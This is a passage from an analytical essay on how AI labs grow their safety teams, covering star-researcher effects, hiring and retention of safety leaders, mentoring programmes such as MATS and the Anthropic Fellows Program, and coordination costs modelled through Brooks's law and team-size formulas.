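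Each star had an average of 47 such co-authors. If each co-author's output falls by 5%, the combined loss equals the output of about 2.4 co-authors. The stars had published about 140 papers each and the co-authors 88, so a star's own output equaled that of roughly 1.6 co-authors. By this crude estimate, a leading scientist may contribute more through colleagues than through his or her own papers.

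The loss was larger for co-authors who worked on topics similar to the star's. Azoulay and colleagues put it at 12.2% for the quarter whose research was closest, although their regression coefficients seem to imply about 17% in total. Co-authors of the most heavily cited stars also tended to lose more. Neither working at the same institution nor the size of the star's grants made a clear difference. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas, and that losing access to money or contacts mattered less.

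This supports paying a great deal for a few experienced safety researchers, with some reservations. The co-authors were established scientists, many of whom ran their own laboratories, and Azoulay and colleagues warn that their results do not measure mentorship. The study also covers only the very top of a mature field. A typical senior member of a safety team is not comparable to a scientist with 8,000 citations, and Azoulay and colleagues doubted that the death of a "humdrum" co-author would have a similar effect.

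A star scientist can also hold a field back. According to *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, people who had not worked with a star publish more in the star's field after the star dies, and outsiders seem reluctant to challenge a field's leader who is still alive. If safety research works the same way, a lab with two or three dominant figures may have very productive colleagues around them but fewer people trying something different.

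### Shortages the labs create

A team can also be short of experienced people because of how its company hires, pays and treats them. The clearest example is the headcount rules that held back some of the organisations MATS Research interviewed, though it did not name or count them, and some may not have been labs. A team's belief that it could use more people is not conclusive either, since most teams in a large company probably believe that. But if a lab is adding thousands of employees elsewhere and its safety team cannot open a post, someone has decided that other teams should come first.

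Job descriptions can create a shortage too. yams and colleagues found that people with management skills are common outside AI safety, and that organisations often hire managers who have little experience of the field. Yet managers were among the people growing organisations lacked. Anthropic's interpretability team wanted a manager who had worked in a research or engineering environment, liked managing people and projects, and was enthusiastic about the team's agenda and mission. Few people meet all those conditions. yams predicted that Anthropic would loosen the requirements if the lack of managers became a serious obstacle, and said that Google DeepMind had already done so by separating people managers from research leads.

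A manager from another industry can take over hiring, planning and performance reviews, but probably can't tell a junior researcher which experiment to drop. That takes research taste, which is much harder to bring in from outside. yams and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to hire Connectors from outside the field, because people learn to reason about AI safety by doing it for a long time. Iterators are easier to hire because universities and industry train many of them, but they can need six months or more to learn the field. The lack of experienced research leaders therefore looks like the most natural part of the shortage, at least for the next few years.

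Competition makes the shortage worse, because a lab's capability teams, which make its models more powerful, need many of the same strong engineers and experimenters. Safety teams inside a lab can probably offer similar pay, but nonprofits can't. The top salary advertised by METR, a nonprofit, is $503,000, about two-fifths of Anthropic's average annual cost per employee at the rate in its stock-market filing. New labs add to the demand, because a new company that wants a serious safety team needs experienced people immediately and has to hire most of them from existing teams.

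These choices probably matter a lot because the labs are so large. Moving 1% of the other staff at the four labs in Glass.ai's estimates to safety would have added about 106 people to the safety teams, an increase of 28%. Not all of them would have been suitable, but the labs already employ many experienced researchers who could learn safety work.

### Losing the people a lab already has

Gizmodo has noted how often OpenAI loses the people who lead its safety work. Jan Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved his Superalignment team. Miles Brundage, who led work on readiness for artificial general intelligence, left that October, and Andrea Vallone left about a year later. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team, which Gizmodo considered Superalignment's successor. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned that summer, a few days before Johannes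 Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left.

Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* also reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July 2026, and that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year. OpenAI has now lost seven leaders in a little over two years, and it presumably has only a few dozen people with comparable experience.

OpenAI may have lost little if the safety leaders who left were underperforming. One of Axios's sources described the wider run of executive departures, which included the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, as a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. However, the source was anonymous and was not speaking specifically about safety. OpenAI also had a successor ready for Heidecke. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams there, became interim head of safety systems under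 Mia Glaese, the head of alignment. The company therefore did have other senior people, though each promotion leaves fewer people below.

When a leader moves to another lab, as Vallone did, the field keeps the person but may still lose some of the team's shared knowledge. People who have worked together know which ideas have failed, who is good at what and which colleagues' results to trust, and a company loses much of that knowledge when it dissolves their team. Junior staff lose a supervisor, and the next leader has to get to know them before giving them much freedom. Experienced people may also hesitate to join a company that has disbanded two safety teams, which would make senior hires harder to find even if enough qualified people exist.

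The damage may be slow to appear. In Azoulay and colleagues' study, co-authors' output took years to fall clearly, and a safety team can also keep working for a while from the plans of a leader who has left. If papers and safeguards haven't dropped off a year after the departure, that doesn't show the leader was easy to replace. The comparison is imperfect, since former colleagues can still read what a living researcher publishes, but much of a lab's safety work is confidential.

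### Moving engineers from other teams

In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. A few months earlier, Glass.ai had estimated that Anthropic's entire safety staff was smaller, at 119 people.

Transfers like this should help a lot with implementation work, which labs already staff largely from within, because the engineers know the company's systems and production standards. The move also partly eased a shortage of security skills, which are among those labs most want. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, nearly half of the AI lab posts on the 80,000 Hours job board asked for information security skills, and very few programmes train people in AI security.

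Transfers help research much less. An excellent product engineer may become a good Iterator within months, but won't quickly learn to choose research directions and would need guidance from senior researchers who are already short of time.

It's also unclear how much of the move counts as growth in safety. Good security directly reduces risk from the lab's models by making a dangerous model harder to steal. Reliability work may be little more than keeping the service running. Privacy work protects users but has little to do with whether a model behaves well. Counting all 150 as safety staff would more than double the team's headcount without adding any research.

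Anthropic could move quickly, though, because the 150 people were already on staff, working on products. It didn't have to hire them or wait for fellowships to train them. For work that experienced engineers can do, the limit on a lab's safety effort seems to be how much product work its executives are willing to give up.

### What employers cannot know about the people they reject

Neither MATS study can show how good the rejected candidates were. Hiring managers see how the people they hire turn out, but rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done. They therefore learn mostly from bad hires, not from turning down excellent candidates, and may become too cautious.

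So when employers say that few applicants are good enough, they are describing their own standard, and they may well be right about it. But we can't tell from the interviews whether a lab that rejected 95 of 100 candidates turned away 95 weak ones, or 75 weak ones and 20 good ones. In the invented example of 1,000 applicants, the value of the next 50 depended heavily on how accurately the lab ranked them, and interviewing the people who did the ranking is a poor way to measure that accuracy.

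The interviews also leave out organisations that have not been founded yet. One reader of the 2024 study said that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company "how many CEOs they want". An organisation built around its founder's idea will naturally say none, although a new organisation might need one. yams and colleagues deliberately said little about what founders need. MATS also has an interest in the subject, since it trains people for these jobs and raises money to do so.

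Hobbhahn's opposing belief, that the field rejects several times as many useful people as it employs, has the same weakness, because he didn't follow up the applicants he thought good enough. A lab could test both claims fairly cheaply. It could offer places to 10 people chosen at random from the 40 candidates just below its usual cut-off, and after a year compare them with its ordinary hires, using reviewers who don't know which are which. Ten people is a small sample, but if most did as well as the ordinary hires, the lab would know that it had been turning away people it needed.

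## How many junior researchers can one senior researcher develop?

If a lab hired ten of the people it usually turns away, somebody would have to supervise them. An earlier example assumed, as a placeholder, that one new hire takes up a quarter of a senior colleague's week. Mentoring programmes publish enough about hours, participant numbers and results to improve on that estimate, but they don't publish the most important figure, the share of juniors who later become mentors themselves.

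### A model of supervision

Suppose that a senior researcher can give 10 hours a week to mentoring and that each junior needs 4 of them. The senior can then take 2.5 juniors, and ten seniors can take 25. (The half is a junior who has two supervisors.)

Suppose that 40% of those 25 juniors become mentors after three years. That adds ten mentors, and if none of the original ten has left, the lab has 20, which is growth of about 26% a year.

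Let H be the hours a senior gives to mentoring, h the hours each junior needs, c the share of juniors who become mentors and T the years that takes. Each senior produces c × H/h new mentors in one training period, so

annual growth = (1 + c × H/h)^(1/T) − 1

Here c × H/h is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, and 2^(1/3) − 1 is 0.26.

All four inputs are illustrative. The number of technical safety staff across the field also doubled between 2022 and 2025, but that count includes people who arrived already trained, so it doesn't confirm the model. The next table uses different inputs.

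| What changes | Juniors per senior | New mentors per senior | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 1 in 3 years | 26% |
| Each junior needs 2 hours | 5 | 2 in 3 years | 44% |
| Each junior needs 8 hours | 1.25 | 0.5 in 3 years | 14% |
| 20% become mentors | 2.5 | 0.5 in 3 years | 14% |
| Training takes 2 years | 2.5 | 1 in 2 years | 41% |
| Training takes 5 years | 2.5 | 1 in 5 years | 15% |
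| 8 hours, 20% and 5 years together | 1.25 | 0.25 in 5 years | 5% |

At 44% a year, a lab's mentor pool doubles in about two years. At 5%, it takes more than 15.

Departures also slow growth. If a tenth of the mentors leave each year, about seven of the original ten remain after three years, so the pool reaches 17 instead of 20 and growth falls to 20% a year.

Hours per junior (h) and the share of juniors who become mentors (c) affect growth only through c × H/h, where H is the mentoring hours available. If a lab halves the hours each junior gets and takes twice as many juniors, it produces more mentors only if each junior's chance of becoming one falls by less than half.

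In the model, a junior who needs 4 hours of mentoring a week takes up a tenth of a senior's 40-hour week. If the junior produces more than a tenth of what the senior does, the lab's research output rises at once, even before the junior becomes a mentor. On these assumptions, there seems to be little reason other than salary for a lab to turn down a capable junior. Labs that do probably think that a new employee needs far more than 4 hours a week, or that their seniors won't spend 10 hours a week mentoring.

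### What mentors do in practice

MATS gives its fellows a mentor for 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research. The first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. The winter 2023–24 cohort had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, though MATS also lists 23 mentors for it. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and its *Summer 2026* reports 120 and 100.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
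|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

Mentors wanted more scholars than the last column shows, so it does not prove that a mentor can handle only one or two. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS did not have the money to give most mentors as many scholars as they asked for. In summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors and MATS ended up with 57. The number of mentors grew from 7 to 100 in four years, or 94% a year, which is much faster than anybody trains new ones. MATS must have been recruiting experienced people who had not mentored for it before, and at some point few of them will be left.

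The number of scholars per mentor also varies widely around these averages. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, mentored 10 of the 63 scholars in that winter cohort, and by 2026 he had worked with about 60. One mentor who can supervise ten people adds as much capacity as four who supervise 2.5 each.

Mentoring hours are lower than in the model. Scholars in the winter cohort reported that their mentor spent a median of 2 hours and a mean of 3 hours a week communicating with them. In 2026 MATS promised fellows at least one hour a week. At the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that hosts some fellows, 2 to 3 hours is "not uncommon". At 2 hours each, a mentor with 10 hours a week could take five fellows.

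A lab probably cannot run its junior staff on 2 hours a week. Those hours leave out the time mentors spend alone reading drafts, thinking up projects and screening applicants. Fellows also work on self-contained projects, while a new employee has to learn a large codebase and fit in with colleagues. And MATS picks people who need little help, so an employee who started further back would need more. MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants that winter, and according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's data, it made about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants for summer 2026. As yams and colleagues explain, choosing applicants who are "90 percent of the way there" is more reliable for MATS than training even a very fast learner from scratch.

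Mentoring takes time away from research even when it is efficient. In a MATS survey, 95% of mentors said that time spent on one more scholar would come out of their own projects, and 20% said it would also come out of the time they gave their other scholars. So the 10 hours in the model depends on what mentors choose. A lab that rewarded its senior researchers for mentoring could probably get more mentoring hours from them, but would get less research in the meantime.

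There is much less evidence on how many juniors become mentors. Mentors in the winter cohort judged that 41% of the 56 scholars they evaluated could get a job offer from a lab's safety team within a year, and that 16% could found a new safety organisation. Someone who could found an organisation could presumably supervise people, so 16% might be a cautious guess for c, which would cut growth in the model to 12% a year. MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but that figure is an upper limit for c because many of them will never supervise anyone.

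Training also takes longer than twelve weeks. According to *Applying to MATS*, about 75% of fellows go on to an extension of 6 to 12 months, so a typical fellow spends closer to a year under a mentor and still has to become senior afterwards.

All this would be easier if a lab could spot future mentors in advance and give every place to one of them, but nobody seems able to do so. *MATS fellow selection* found that information from applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in, but were almost no help in predicting how fellows then performed.

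### Two thousand fellows a year

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish programmes in 2026, but it counts places rather than people, so anyone who finishes two programmes that year is counted twice. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers more than 600 alumni, found 13 who had gone straight between MATS and SPAR, another research programme, and 16 more who had gone between MATS and two other programmes. MATS will add to the total because it has moved to three cohorts a year, and it opened its first autumn cohort on 28 September 2026.

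The field can supervise 2,000 fellows a year during their fellowships. If each fellowship lasts four months, about 670 fellows need supervision at any one time. At 2 hours a week each, they need 1,340 hours of mentoring a week, which 134 mentors could provide by giving 10 hours a week each.

Mentoring becomes a problem when participants finish their programmes. Subtracting a quarter to account for people who attend two programmes or leave the field leaves 1,500. If all of them took junior jobs and needed 4 hours of mentoring a week, they would occupy 600 mentors for 10 hours a week each. That is as many people as worked in technical AI safety in 2025, many of whom were juniors, and another 1,500 would arrive a year later. Even if each junior needed only 2 hours, half the field would have to mentor for 10 hours a week.

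A fellowship place is much easier to create than a job because it takes a little of a senior researcher's time over a few months, whereas a safety team that hires the fellow takes on the supervision for years.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program as a test

Anthropic's fellowship grew unusually quickly, so it offers a rough test of whether mentoring gets worse at scale. Anthropic announced it as a pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, who would start in March 2025 and spend six months on research with Anthropic mentors. It hoped that every fellow would produce a paper as first or joint first author. Anthropic reported in a later job posting, for May and July 2026, that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time offer. By October 2026 more than 200 people had taken part, and Anthropic said that over 65% had published work from their fellowship and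 over 35% of past fellows had joined the company.

The programme appears to have become slightly less productive per person as it grew. If the 80% described 15 fellows and the 65% described 200, the formula output = A × N^λ would give a λ of about 0.92. If the earlier posting already covered 50 fellows, λ would be 0.85.

There may have been no drop. Papers take time, and some of the 200 had finished recently or were perhaps still at work. Suppose 140 of them had enough time to publish and 80% did, while only 30% of the other 60 had published so far. The overall figure would be 65%, even though the programme was as productive as before.

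The hiring figures measure different things, because people sometimes turn down offers. If 42% of fellows received offers and five in six accepted, 35% would join. The groups may also differ, because Anthropic gives the 35% for past cohorts but the 65% simply for "fellows", who may include people still working on a project.

The programme also changed as it grew. Projects now last four months instead of six, so each fellow has less time to finish a paper. Anthropic has added mentors from more research areas, including AI security, where the main result is sometimes a safeguard. One early fellow developed a way to block whole classes of new jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) after seeing only a few attacks, and Anthropic made it a key part of the protections on its more capable models. Counting papers doesn't distinguish that work from any other published paper.

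The biggest gap is the number of mentors, which Anthropic doesn't report. If it grew in step with the number of fellows, the results don't show how many people one mentor can develop. They do suggest that a company can expand such a programme more than tenfold in under two years without fellows' output collapsing.

MATS's experience is similar. *MATS fellow selection* reports that mentors rated their fellows between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 on average in each of the four cohorts before summer 2026. Mentors chose the people they rated and may have rated them generously, so the steady ratings are only weak evidence. MATS also lowered the number of fellows per mentor over this period, and neither programme has tested what happens when the same mentors take twice as many people.

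### What happens to the students of busy scientists

*Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan et al., 2022) links mentoring and publication records for 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. It measures a student's group size by how many people the same mentor trained within five years of the student's graduation. It counts a student as having "survived" in academia if they trained at least one person in the next 25 years. The share of students who survive roughly corresponds to c in the model, the share of juniors who become mentors.

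Among students who graduated in the 1990s, those from the largest quarter of groups were 30 to 40% less likely to stay in academia than those from the smallest quarter. Xing and colleagues think students in large groups compete for the mentor's limited time.

Suppose a senior researcher doubles their load from 2.5 juniors to 5, and each junior's chance of becoming a mentor falls by 35%, from 40% to 26%. The senior then produces 1.3 new mentors every three years instead of 1, and the pool of mentors grows by 32% a year instead of 26%. On these numbers, overloading mentors helps the field even though it leaves each junior worse off. Groups in the largest quarter may be more than twice the size of those in the smallest, which would strengthen this conclusion.

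Students from large groups who stayed in academia had more students and more citations a year than those from small groups. Perhaps large groups train people better in some ways, or perhaps only the strongest students stay. The high dropout rate may also have little to do with mentoring. Universities have far fewer permanent posts than graduates, and a student who leaves for a good job in industry counts as a dropout here. In AI safety, it is the senior posts that stay empty, so juniors might not drop out at a similar rate.

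The evidence from mathematics is more complicated. Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. They counted how many students each one trained, and compared the results with 1,000 randomized family trees in which the number of students a mentor trained had no connection to the number those students went on to train. Students of mentors who trained fewer than three people went on to train 37% more students than expected. Among mentors who trained ten or more, students from the first third of the mentor's career trained 29% more than expected, and students from the last third trained 31% fewer.

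One explanation is that successful mentors spend less time on each student as they get older and busier. If that is right, a lab should worry about assigning more juniors to its most famous researchers. But Malmgren and colleagues point out that ambitious students may seek out rising mentors early, and that students with less interest in mentoring may arrive later. They also question how far the pattern extends beyond mathematics. The number of students someone trained correlated with their publications and with membership of the US National Academy of Sciences, but it does not measure how good those students were.

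Both studies compare students who chose their mentors or were chosen by them. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality matters*, avoided this selection problem by studying the Nazi government's dismissal of about 18% of Germany's mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934, most of them because they were Jewish. Some departments lost more than half their staff and others lost nobody, for reasons unrelated to their students' talent. Waldinger followed everyone who took a mathematics doctorate at a German university between 1923 and 1938.

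He measured a department's quality by the average citations of its professors. An increase of one standard deviation in quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, of becoming a full professor by 10 points, and of ever being cited by 16 points. It also added 6.3 lifetime citations, compared with about 11 for the average student. Times Higher Education reports that students of highly cited professors suffered most.

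This is the best evidence that able mentors make their students better researchers, rather than just attracting better students. Students in the damaged departments also lived through a purge, so some of the harm may have come from the upheaval. Still, a lab that assigns juniors to whichever mentor is available should expect fewer of them to become senior. If one standard deviation in mentor quality raised c from 40% to 50%, the mentor pool in the model would grow by 31% a year.

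Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) compared students of mentors who would later win prizes with similar students of other mentors. According to Kellogg Insight, their data linked 37,157 scientists and mentees to the 1,167,518 papers they wrote between 1960 and 2017. The future prizewinners' students were two to four times as likely to reach the top of their fields, which, according to Chemistry World, meant winning a prize, joining the National Academy or ranking in the most-cited quarter of the field. Some of the gap is probably selection, because students don't pick mentors at random and matching cannot remove every difference in talent.

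Their most useful finding for a safety team is that the students who did best worked on their own topics rather than their mentor's. Uzzi advised mentees to learn a mentor's tacit knowledge and use it to do original work. A lab that assigns every junior researcher to a senior researcher's backlog of experiments may complete many of them but end up with fewer people who can choose a research direction.

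Sharing supervision may also help. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields and found that doctoral students benefited from having several supervisors instead of one. Students whose supervisors came from very different specialisms were more likely to train many people later, but also more likely to train nobody. Some MATS projects already have co-mentors, who attend meetings and give feedback while one primary mentor makes the main decisions.

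### Managers who are not star researchers

Much of the work of supervising a junior researcher needs no research taste, such as asking how the project is going, noticing that two people have fallen out, keeping the plan up to date and reminding everyone of deadlines. If a research manager does this, the senior researcher can spend more time on the science.

MATS ran a trial with one mentor, Ethan Perez, in autumn 2023. A staff member met each of his scholars every week, asked about progress and obstacles, and sent him a short report. Perez said the notes provided almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins. MATS then offered research managers throughout the winter programme, and 92% of the scholars who answered its final survey met one at least once.

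MATS asked scholars and mentors how much more they had accomplished because of their research manager, and the median answer in each group was 10%. When asked about hours, the median scholar reported 10 extra productive hours over the ten weeks and the median mentor reported 4. The scholars' two answers do not agree, since 10% of ten full-time weeks is about 40 hours. There was also no comparison group, and people tend to give generous ratings to colleagues who have helped them.

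Four hours in ten weeks is 24 minutes a week. Adding that to the 10 hours in the model would let a mentor take 2.6 juniors instead of 2.5. If a manager instead took over one of the 4 hours that each junior needs, a senior could take 3.3 juniors, and the mentor pool would grow by 33% a year. Perez's experience fits the larger estimate and the survey fits the smaller one. However, most mentors that winter had fewer scholars than they wanted, so few of them needed a manager's help to take on more. Fifty-seven percent of mentors said they probably would not have done the manager's work themselves, which suggests that much of the benefit was extra support for juniors, not time saved.

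Research managers also need some knowledge of research. Of the mentors who had a research manager, 40% suggested that the manager could have more research experience. However, 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, which draws on a conversation with Ryan Kidd of MATS, says that a great research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher, and that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do the job well. MATS employs research managers and has an interest in promoting the role, but both views are plausible. A manager who understands the experiments can take over more of the 4 hours than one who only handles scheduling.

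Such managers are scarce too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists them among the hardest senior research posts to fill, and 80,000 Hours notes that people drawn to AI safety usually want to do research themselves. But a lab could teach an experienced project manager from another industry enough about its work to do the job much faster than it could train another senior researcher.

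## Does coordination cost cancel the gain from more people?

Mentoring mainly takes up senior people's time, but everyone on a team has to keep up with their colleagues, and a bigger team has more of them. The best-known argument that this can cancel the benefit of hiring comes from Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system. He wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim known as Brooks's law.

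Brooks reasoned that new people need time to learn a project before they are useful, and that the people teaching them have to stop their own work. People whose work overlaps also have to talk to each other, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. A group of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so growing from 10 people to 40 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 780, about 17 times as many.

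Brooks's law combines the temporary cost of growing fast with the lasting cost of being large, so it helps to work them out separately.

### Hiring just before a deadline

Suppose a team of ten, each producing one unit of work a quarter, hires five people. In their first quarter, the newcomers work at 25% of full speed and each takes up 30% of a colleague's time. The existing staff lose 1.5 units and the newcomers add 1.25, so the team produces 9.75 units instead of 10. In the second quarter, the newcomers work at 75% and each takes up only 10% of a colleague's time. The existing staff lose 0.5 units and the newcomers add 3.75, so the team produces 13.25.

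The five hires slightly delay a project due in three months. Over six months, the team produces 23 units instead of 20, making up the first quarter's loss about a week into the second.

The result depends on who does the teaching. Suppose the teachers are senior people who each produce two units a quarter, and the team's total is still 10. Output then falls to 8.25 units in the first quarter and rises to 12.75 in the second. The team is still ahead after six months, but only by one unit.

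In this example, each newcomer reduces the team's output by 0.05 units in the first quarter, however many join. Rohin Shah instead warned that the marginal person might become a net loss if Google DeepMind's safety team grew quickly by more than 25%. For such a threshold to exist, each extra newcomer must slow the team more than the one before, perhaps because the best teachers run out of time and worse ones take over.

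Tarek Abdel-Hamid tested Brooks's law in the 1980s by simulating software projects. In his simulations, adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but did not always make it later. The worked example has the same pattern. Without the hires, the team uses 20 person-quarters to produce 20 units over six months. With them, it uses 30 to produce 23, so each unit takes 30% more labor. Simulation results depend on their assumptions, though, and the answer for a real team depends on how quickly its newcomers learn.

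A lab that hires safety staff because a launch in six weeks looks risky will probably get less done before that launch. Those hires will help with the launch after next. Engineers who transfer from another team in the same company can help sooner, because they already know its systems. If the five newcomers are transfers who start at 60% of full productivity and each take up only 0.1 of a colleague's time, the team produces 12.5 units in the first quarter. So when a deadline is close, a lab should look for help inside the company.

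### When everybody talks to everybody

Now suppose the newcomers have learned the job, and that keeping up with each colleague takes half an hour of everyone's 40-hour week. In a group of n people, each person has 40 − 0.5 × (n−1) hours left for other work.

| People in one group | Pairs | Working hours left per person | Working hours left in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 35.5 | 355 |
| 20 | 190 | 30.5 | 610 |
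| 40 | 780 | 20.5 | 820 |
| 60 | 1,770 | 10.5 | 630 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 0.5 | 40 |

Total output peaks at about 40 people. A group of 60 produces hardly more than a group of 20, and in a group of 81 nobody does any work. In the formula output = A × N^λ, doubling from 10 to 20 people corresponds to a λ of 0.78, and doubling from 20 to 40 corresponds to a λ of 0.43. The formula no longer applies beyond the peak.

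A sensible manager would divide a group of 40 into smaller teams. If the 40 people work in four teams of ten and only the four team leads talk across teams, there are 45 pairs in each team and six among the leads, for a total of 186 instead of 780. Each pair takes an hour a week (half an hour from each person), which leaves 1,414 of the 1,600 hours for other work, 72% more than the single group has.

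A lab can also keep adding teams like these. Five teams of ten have 1,765 hours left after coordination and ten teams of ten have 3,505, so doubling from 50 to 100 people multiplies output by 1.99, which is a λ of 0.99. If a lab can divide its safety work this neatly, coordination will barely reduce the gain from adding people as it grows.

Lera and Sornette (2019), in *A Theory of Discrete Hierarchies as Optimal Cost-Adjusted Productivity Organisations*, worked out the general version. They write a group's output as a × N^β − c × N², where a measures how productive people are, c is the cost of coordinating, and β plays the part of λ before anyone pays that cost. Output is highest at

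N = (a × β / 2c)^(1/(2−β))

The half-hour example is the case where β = 1, a = 40.5 and c = 0.5, which puts the peak at 40.5 people.

Lera and Sornette then divide the people into groups that deal with each other through one representative each. If the groups are the right size, coordination cost grows with N^(4/3) instead of N². For 1,000 people, that is roughly 10,000 instead of a million. Adding layers of groups within groups brings the growth close to N, so the cost per person barely rises. In the half-hour example, the single-layer division of 40 people that takes the least time is ten teams of four, at 105 hours a week.

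Lera and Sornette also asked how many people a supervisor should have. If all levels of an organisation contribute about equally to its output, groups of three or four do best. If only the bottom level produces anything and the levels above just coordinate, a supervisor can have from 3 to 20 people. Leads on safety teams usually do research of their own, which is a reason to expect small groups there. But Lera and Sornette derived these numbers from their formula and compared them with human and animal hierarchies in general, and did not test them on research teams.

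All of this assumes that the teams can work independently. Four teams of ten contain 600 pairs of people on different teams. If a quarter of those pairs have to talk, the 40 people have about 1,266 hours left instead of 1,414. If half do, they have 1,117. Both are well above the 820 hours left in a single undivided group, so some division nearly always helps, though how much depends on the work.

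### Evidence from real software projects

Researchers have tested these ideas on open-source projects, where the record of who changed what is public, but the results contradict each other.

Didier Sornette and colleagues found that the output of open-source projects grew faster than the number of developers. Lera and Sornette use an exponent of about 1.5 for such projects, so doubling the group multiplies output by about 2.8. They say this holds for groups of up to 30 to 50 people, and that above that size output may grow only in proportion to headcount or more slowly. Ingo Scholtes and colleagues, by contrast, found that open-source developers each produced less as their teams grew, which they linked to the growing need to coordinate.

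Murić, Abeliuk and colleagues (2019), in *Collaboration Drives Individual Productivity*, pointed out that earlier studies covered only a few hundred groups, all on very popular projects. They counted 40.9 million uploads of changes by 2 million people to 4.7 million projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They looked only at each project's first three months, and only at groups of up to 20 because hardly any are larger. They also counted 23 million edits by 700,000 people to 2.6 million Wikipedia pages, with groups of up to 70.

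On both sites, output grew faster than headcount in small groups, and the extra gain faded as groups got larger. Individuals did more when they had more collaborators, and the gain did not come from a few very active people. People who belonged to several groups put more effort into the larger ones.

A lab cannot expect the same gain. Volunteers can give an exciting project more of their evenings or neglect their other projects, but a safety team's staff already work full time. Busy projects also attract contributors, so some of the link between size and effort may come from the project rather than from the group. And counts of uploads or edits measure activity, so ten small corrections count for ten times as much as one change that took a month.

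Open-source groups also need to talk less than a lab team does. Murić and colleagues call them loosely structured, with no set roles and sometimes no direct communication between members. These groups may need little coordination because people who would need a lot of it never join, or work on something else. A lab's managers can't rely on this self-selection when they assign 40 people to one model.

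Murić and colleagues suggested that earlier researchers disagreed partly because they measured productivity, periods and groups differently. Suppose a project has five regular developers who each make 20 changes a month, and it gains 45 occasional helpers who each make one. Monthly output rises from 100 changes to 145 while headcount rises from 5 to 50, so λ is 0.16, although the regulars are just as productive as before. Now suppose a researcher counts only the people active in a given week. In a quiet week five people make 10 changes, and in the week before a release ten people make 40. That looks like a λ of 2, but the release caused both increases.

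So none of these estimates can be used directly as a safety team's λ. They do cast doubt on the strongest reading of Brooks's law, since output often keeps rising as projects grow. Murić and colleagues cite a result that may be more useful to a lab. On Wikipedia, more editors were associated with better articles only when a small number of them did the planning.

### Work that has to pass through one release

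Most safety research divides easily into separate projects. One group can study what happens inside a model while another tests how well people can supervise AI systems, and the two groups may only need to talk every few weeks. Google DeepMind's staff supervised about 50 outside researchers on separate projects in one year, which would have been impossible if everyone had needed to talk to everyone else.

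The work of preparing a model for release is much harder to divide. OpenAI had about 200 people working on safety, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, which summarises an account by Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board. They included a safety systems team for guardrails and evaluations, a preparedness team for OpenAI's framework on severe risks, an alignment team that helps train models to act in line with human values, a model policy team that develops rules for how models should behave, and other teams that carry out investigations. Two hundred people form 19,900 pairs, and an hour for each pair would take far more than the 8,000 hours they work in a week. If they were divided into 20 teams of ten, with only the leads coordinating across teams, coordination would take 1,090 hours, or 14% of their time.

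But these teams all work on the same model. If the policy team changes a rule, the alignment team may have to retrain the model and the evaluators may have to repeat their tests. A guardrail that blocks dangerous biology questions may also block a medical student's questions, so somebody has to decide which matters more. Many people on different teams need to talk, and some steps have to wait for others.

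Steps that must wait for earlier ones limit how much a larger team can speed up the work, even if coordination takes no time. Suppose a release needs 200 person-weeks of testing that people can divide among themselves, followed by two weeks in which the lab fixes what it found, checks the final version and decides whether to launch. Twenty people finish in 12 weeks, 40 in 7 weeks and 80 in 4.5 weeks. Doubling the team from 20 to 40 makes it 1.7 times as fast, and doubling again makes it 1.6 times as fast. No team, however large, can finish in under two weeks. Computer engineers call the same limit on splitting up a calculation Amdahl's law.

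Short release cycles make this much worse. To finish in 6 weeks instead of 12, the lab has to complete the 200 person-weeks in four weeks instead of ten, which takes 50 people instead of 20. Halving the schedule therefore requires two and a half times the staff, even without any extra time spent on coordination. A lab can make up for some of this by automating tests or starting them on early versions of the model, but it can't keep shortening the schedule and make up the difference by adding people.

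### OpenAI's merger of safety and research

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a 2026 memo that the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before." He attributed this to a much faster pace of model training and much shorter release cycles. The memo, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), announced that OpenAI was bringing its safety and research teams together under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. WIRED reported the change in July 2026.

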